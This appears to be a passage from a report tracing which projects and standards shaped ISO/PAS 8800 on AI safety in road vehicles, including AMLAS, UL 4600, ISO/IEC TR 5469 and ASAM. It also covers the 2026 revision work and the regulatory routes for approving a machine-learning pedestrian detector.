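The University of York is the most important alternative source. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues there published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method with six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and has a reusable argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Hawkins also sits on the British mirror committee for ISO's vehicle electronics subcommittee, which prepared ISO/PAS 8800. York's ideas could therefore have reached the specification without passing through KI Absicherung.

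York's ideas also reached the project, because the consortium took its first safety requirements from a 2020 paper on pedestrian detection by Gauerhof of Bosch with Hawkins and other York researchers. AMLAS's criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, which are close to the original aims of KI Absicherung's data team. If ISO/PAS 8800 resembles the project on data, the reason may therefore be York's influence on both. Burton's position there makes the influences even harder to separate.

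UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 for evaluating autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, is built around a safety case for the whole system. In 2021, Hüger described it as specific to level 4, where the car drives itself within its ODD without a human as backup, and as more detailed on AI than the existing ISO standards. In his reading, it calls for reports on how design decisions affect safety and for strong traceability from those decisions to the evidence. The idea of a safety case for a car with learned components was therefore already established when the ISO/PAS 8800 project began. The consortium knew the standard, but there is no comparable evidence that it shaped particular clauses.

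The clearest source for parts of ISO/PAS 8800 is ISO's own earlier work, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions for all industries. The report classifies AI technologies and describes their properties, risks and test methods. In a proposal for a further standard, BSI notes that the report inspired the ISO/PAS 8800 project. ISO confirms that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's framework on safety properties, virtual and physical testing, development frameworks and redundant architectures. No public document connects KI Absicherung to specific parts of ISO/PAS 8800 as precisely.

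KI Absicherung most likely contributed to the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 and its types of evidence, where a reported submission, shared people and similar content all suggest a link. One of the project's authors led the ISO group, and several partners helped to draft the text. But large parts of ISO/PAS 8800 have other documented sources or cover topics the project did not.

### SOTIF, ISO/TS 5083 and ASAM

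In *AI and Functional Safety*, Simkin (2023) lists two other ISO documents that deal with AI in cars: an annex to SOTIF on the implications of machine learning, and an annex to ISO/TS 5083, a specification on the safety of automated driving systems. ISO says ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises the concepts in both and adds guidance on requirements, safety analysis and evidence.

The SOTIF annex appeared just as the project was ending. Some of the same companies may have worked on both. However, Gimm and Schicktanz do not list the annex among the documents that took up the project's concept, so the only evidence linking it to KI Absicherung is the similarity between the two.

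ISO published ISO/TS 5083 in 2025, after ISO/PAS 8800. Its AI annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so the project may have influenced it indirectly. Hüger listed ISO/TS 5083 among the work under way in 2021, which shows that the consortium followed its development but not that the consortium contributed to it.

The documented influence is from ASAM on the project, which built its description of street scenes on ASAM's OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO formats. The partners also compared their ontology with those of VVM and KI Data Tooling. Gimm and Schicktanz recommend that future projects help merge such descriptions through OpenODD, ASAM's work on describing operational design domains. They also suggest using the project's label specification as input for OpenLABEL, ASAM's format for labelled data.

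These are recommendations, made six months after Fraunhofer IAIS announced that results would go to ASAM. The project's trouble with mismatched files suggests that a common label format helps only if suppliers follow it.

### The standards in late 2026

ISO is replacing ISO/PAS 8800. It marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publishing it. ISO first planned to add *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), also as a PAS, but abandoned the plan on 16 March. By then, a proposal for a full international standard had been registered. ISO added the first two parts of that standard to its official work programme on 7 October 2026, and they are at the start of the drafting process. Manufacturers can use the 2024 specification until these parts are finished.

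*Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts for the whole series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements and describe the safety life cycle, without being specific to any AI technology or application. Later parts can refine these for methods such as machine learning.

KI Absicherung's general approach, an argument from evidence, belongs in the first two parts. Its findings on data, brittleness and misleading confidence scores would fit better in a part on machine learning, but no such part appears among the registered projects yet. They could also go into a technical report that illustrates the 2024 specification with examples. Work on that report began on 2 June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), and the ISO working group on safety and AI is responsible for it. Pedestrian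 detection would be an obvious example, though DIN's entry does not list the planned use cases.

The role of ISO 26262 is less settled. In 2021, machine learning was under discussion for its third edition, but *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) still refers to the 2018 edition. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an analysis of where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. A separate series on AI safety is now under way, so the third edition could refer to that series instead of covering the subject in detail.

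### From a standard to vehicle approval

Compliance with an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. The committee approached regulators early. In September 2021, ISO (2021) presented the project to GRVA, the United Nations working party that prepares rules for automated vehicles. GRVA noted the connection with its own work and agreed to receive updates, but it did not make the standard part of an approval.

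In August 2022, the European Union adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers have to document why their system is free of unreasonable risk, and authorities assess this. An assurance argument in the style of KI Absicherung or ISO/PAS 8800 could form part of that documentation. The regulation as adopted could not require ISO/PAS 8800, which was published more than two years later. Projects such as Safe AI Engineering are still researching how authorities should use such arguments.

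Thomas and Conrad set out the choices for trains, where European rules allow three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. Each has a counterpart for a pedestrian detector:

- **Follow accepted rules.** Thomas and Conrad find no universal set of rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. ISO/PAS 8800 offers general guidance, but engineers still have to design each system for its own hazards.
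- **Compare with a similar system.** Driverless metros are a poor reference for trains on open track, and a car in city traffic has the same problem.
- **Estimate the risk explicitly.** This requires failure rates and their consequences, including how often the detector misses people who matter.

One variant of the second option is to compare the machine with a human, but the result depends heavily on how one measures human performance. A simple assumption is that train drivers make one error in 1,000 hours, which would set a demanding target for a machine. Yet research that Thomas and Conrad cite found that drivers can avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they often see the obstacle too late to stop. A much weaker detector would meet that standard.

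An authority that approves cars would face a similar choice. ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a manufacturer should organise the safety argument for a pedestrian detector and what to do when the detector does not meet a requirement. It does not set the number of pedestrians the detector may miss, so that number and the decision to accept it must come from another source.
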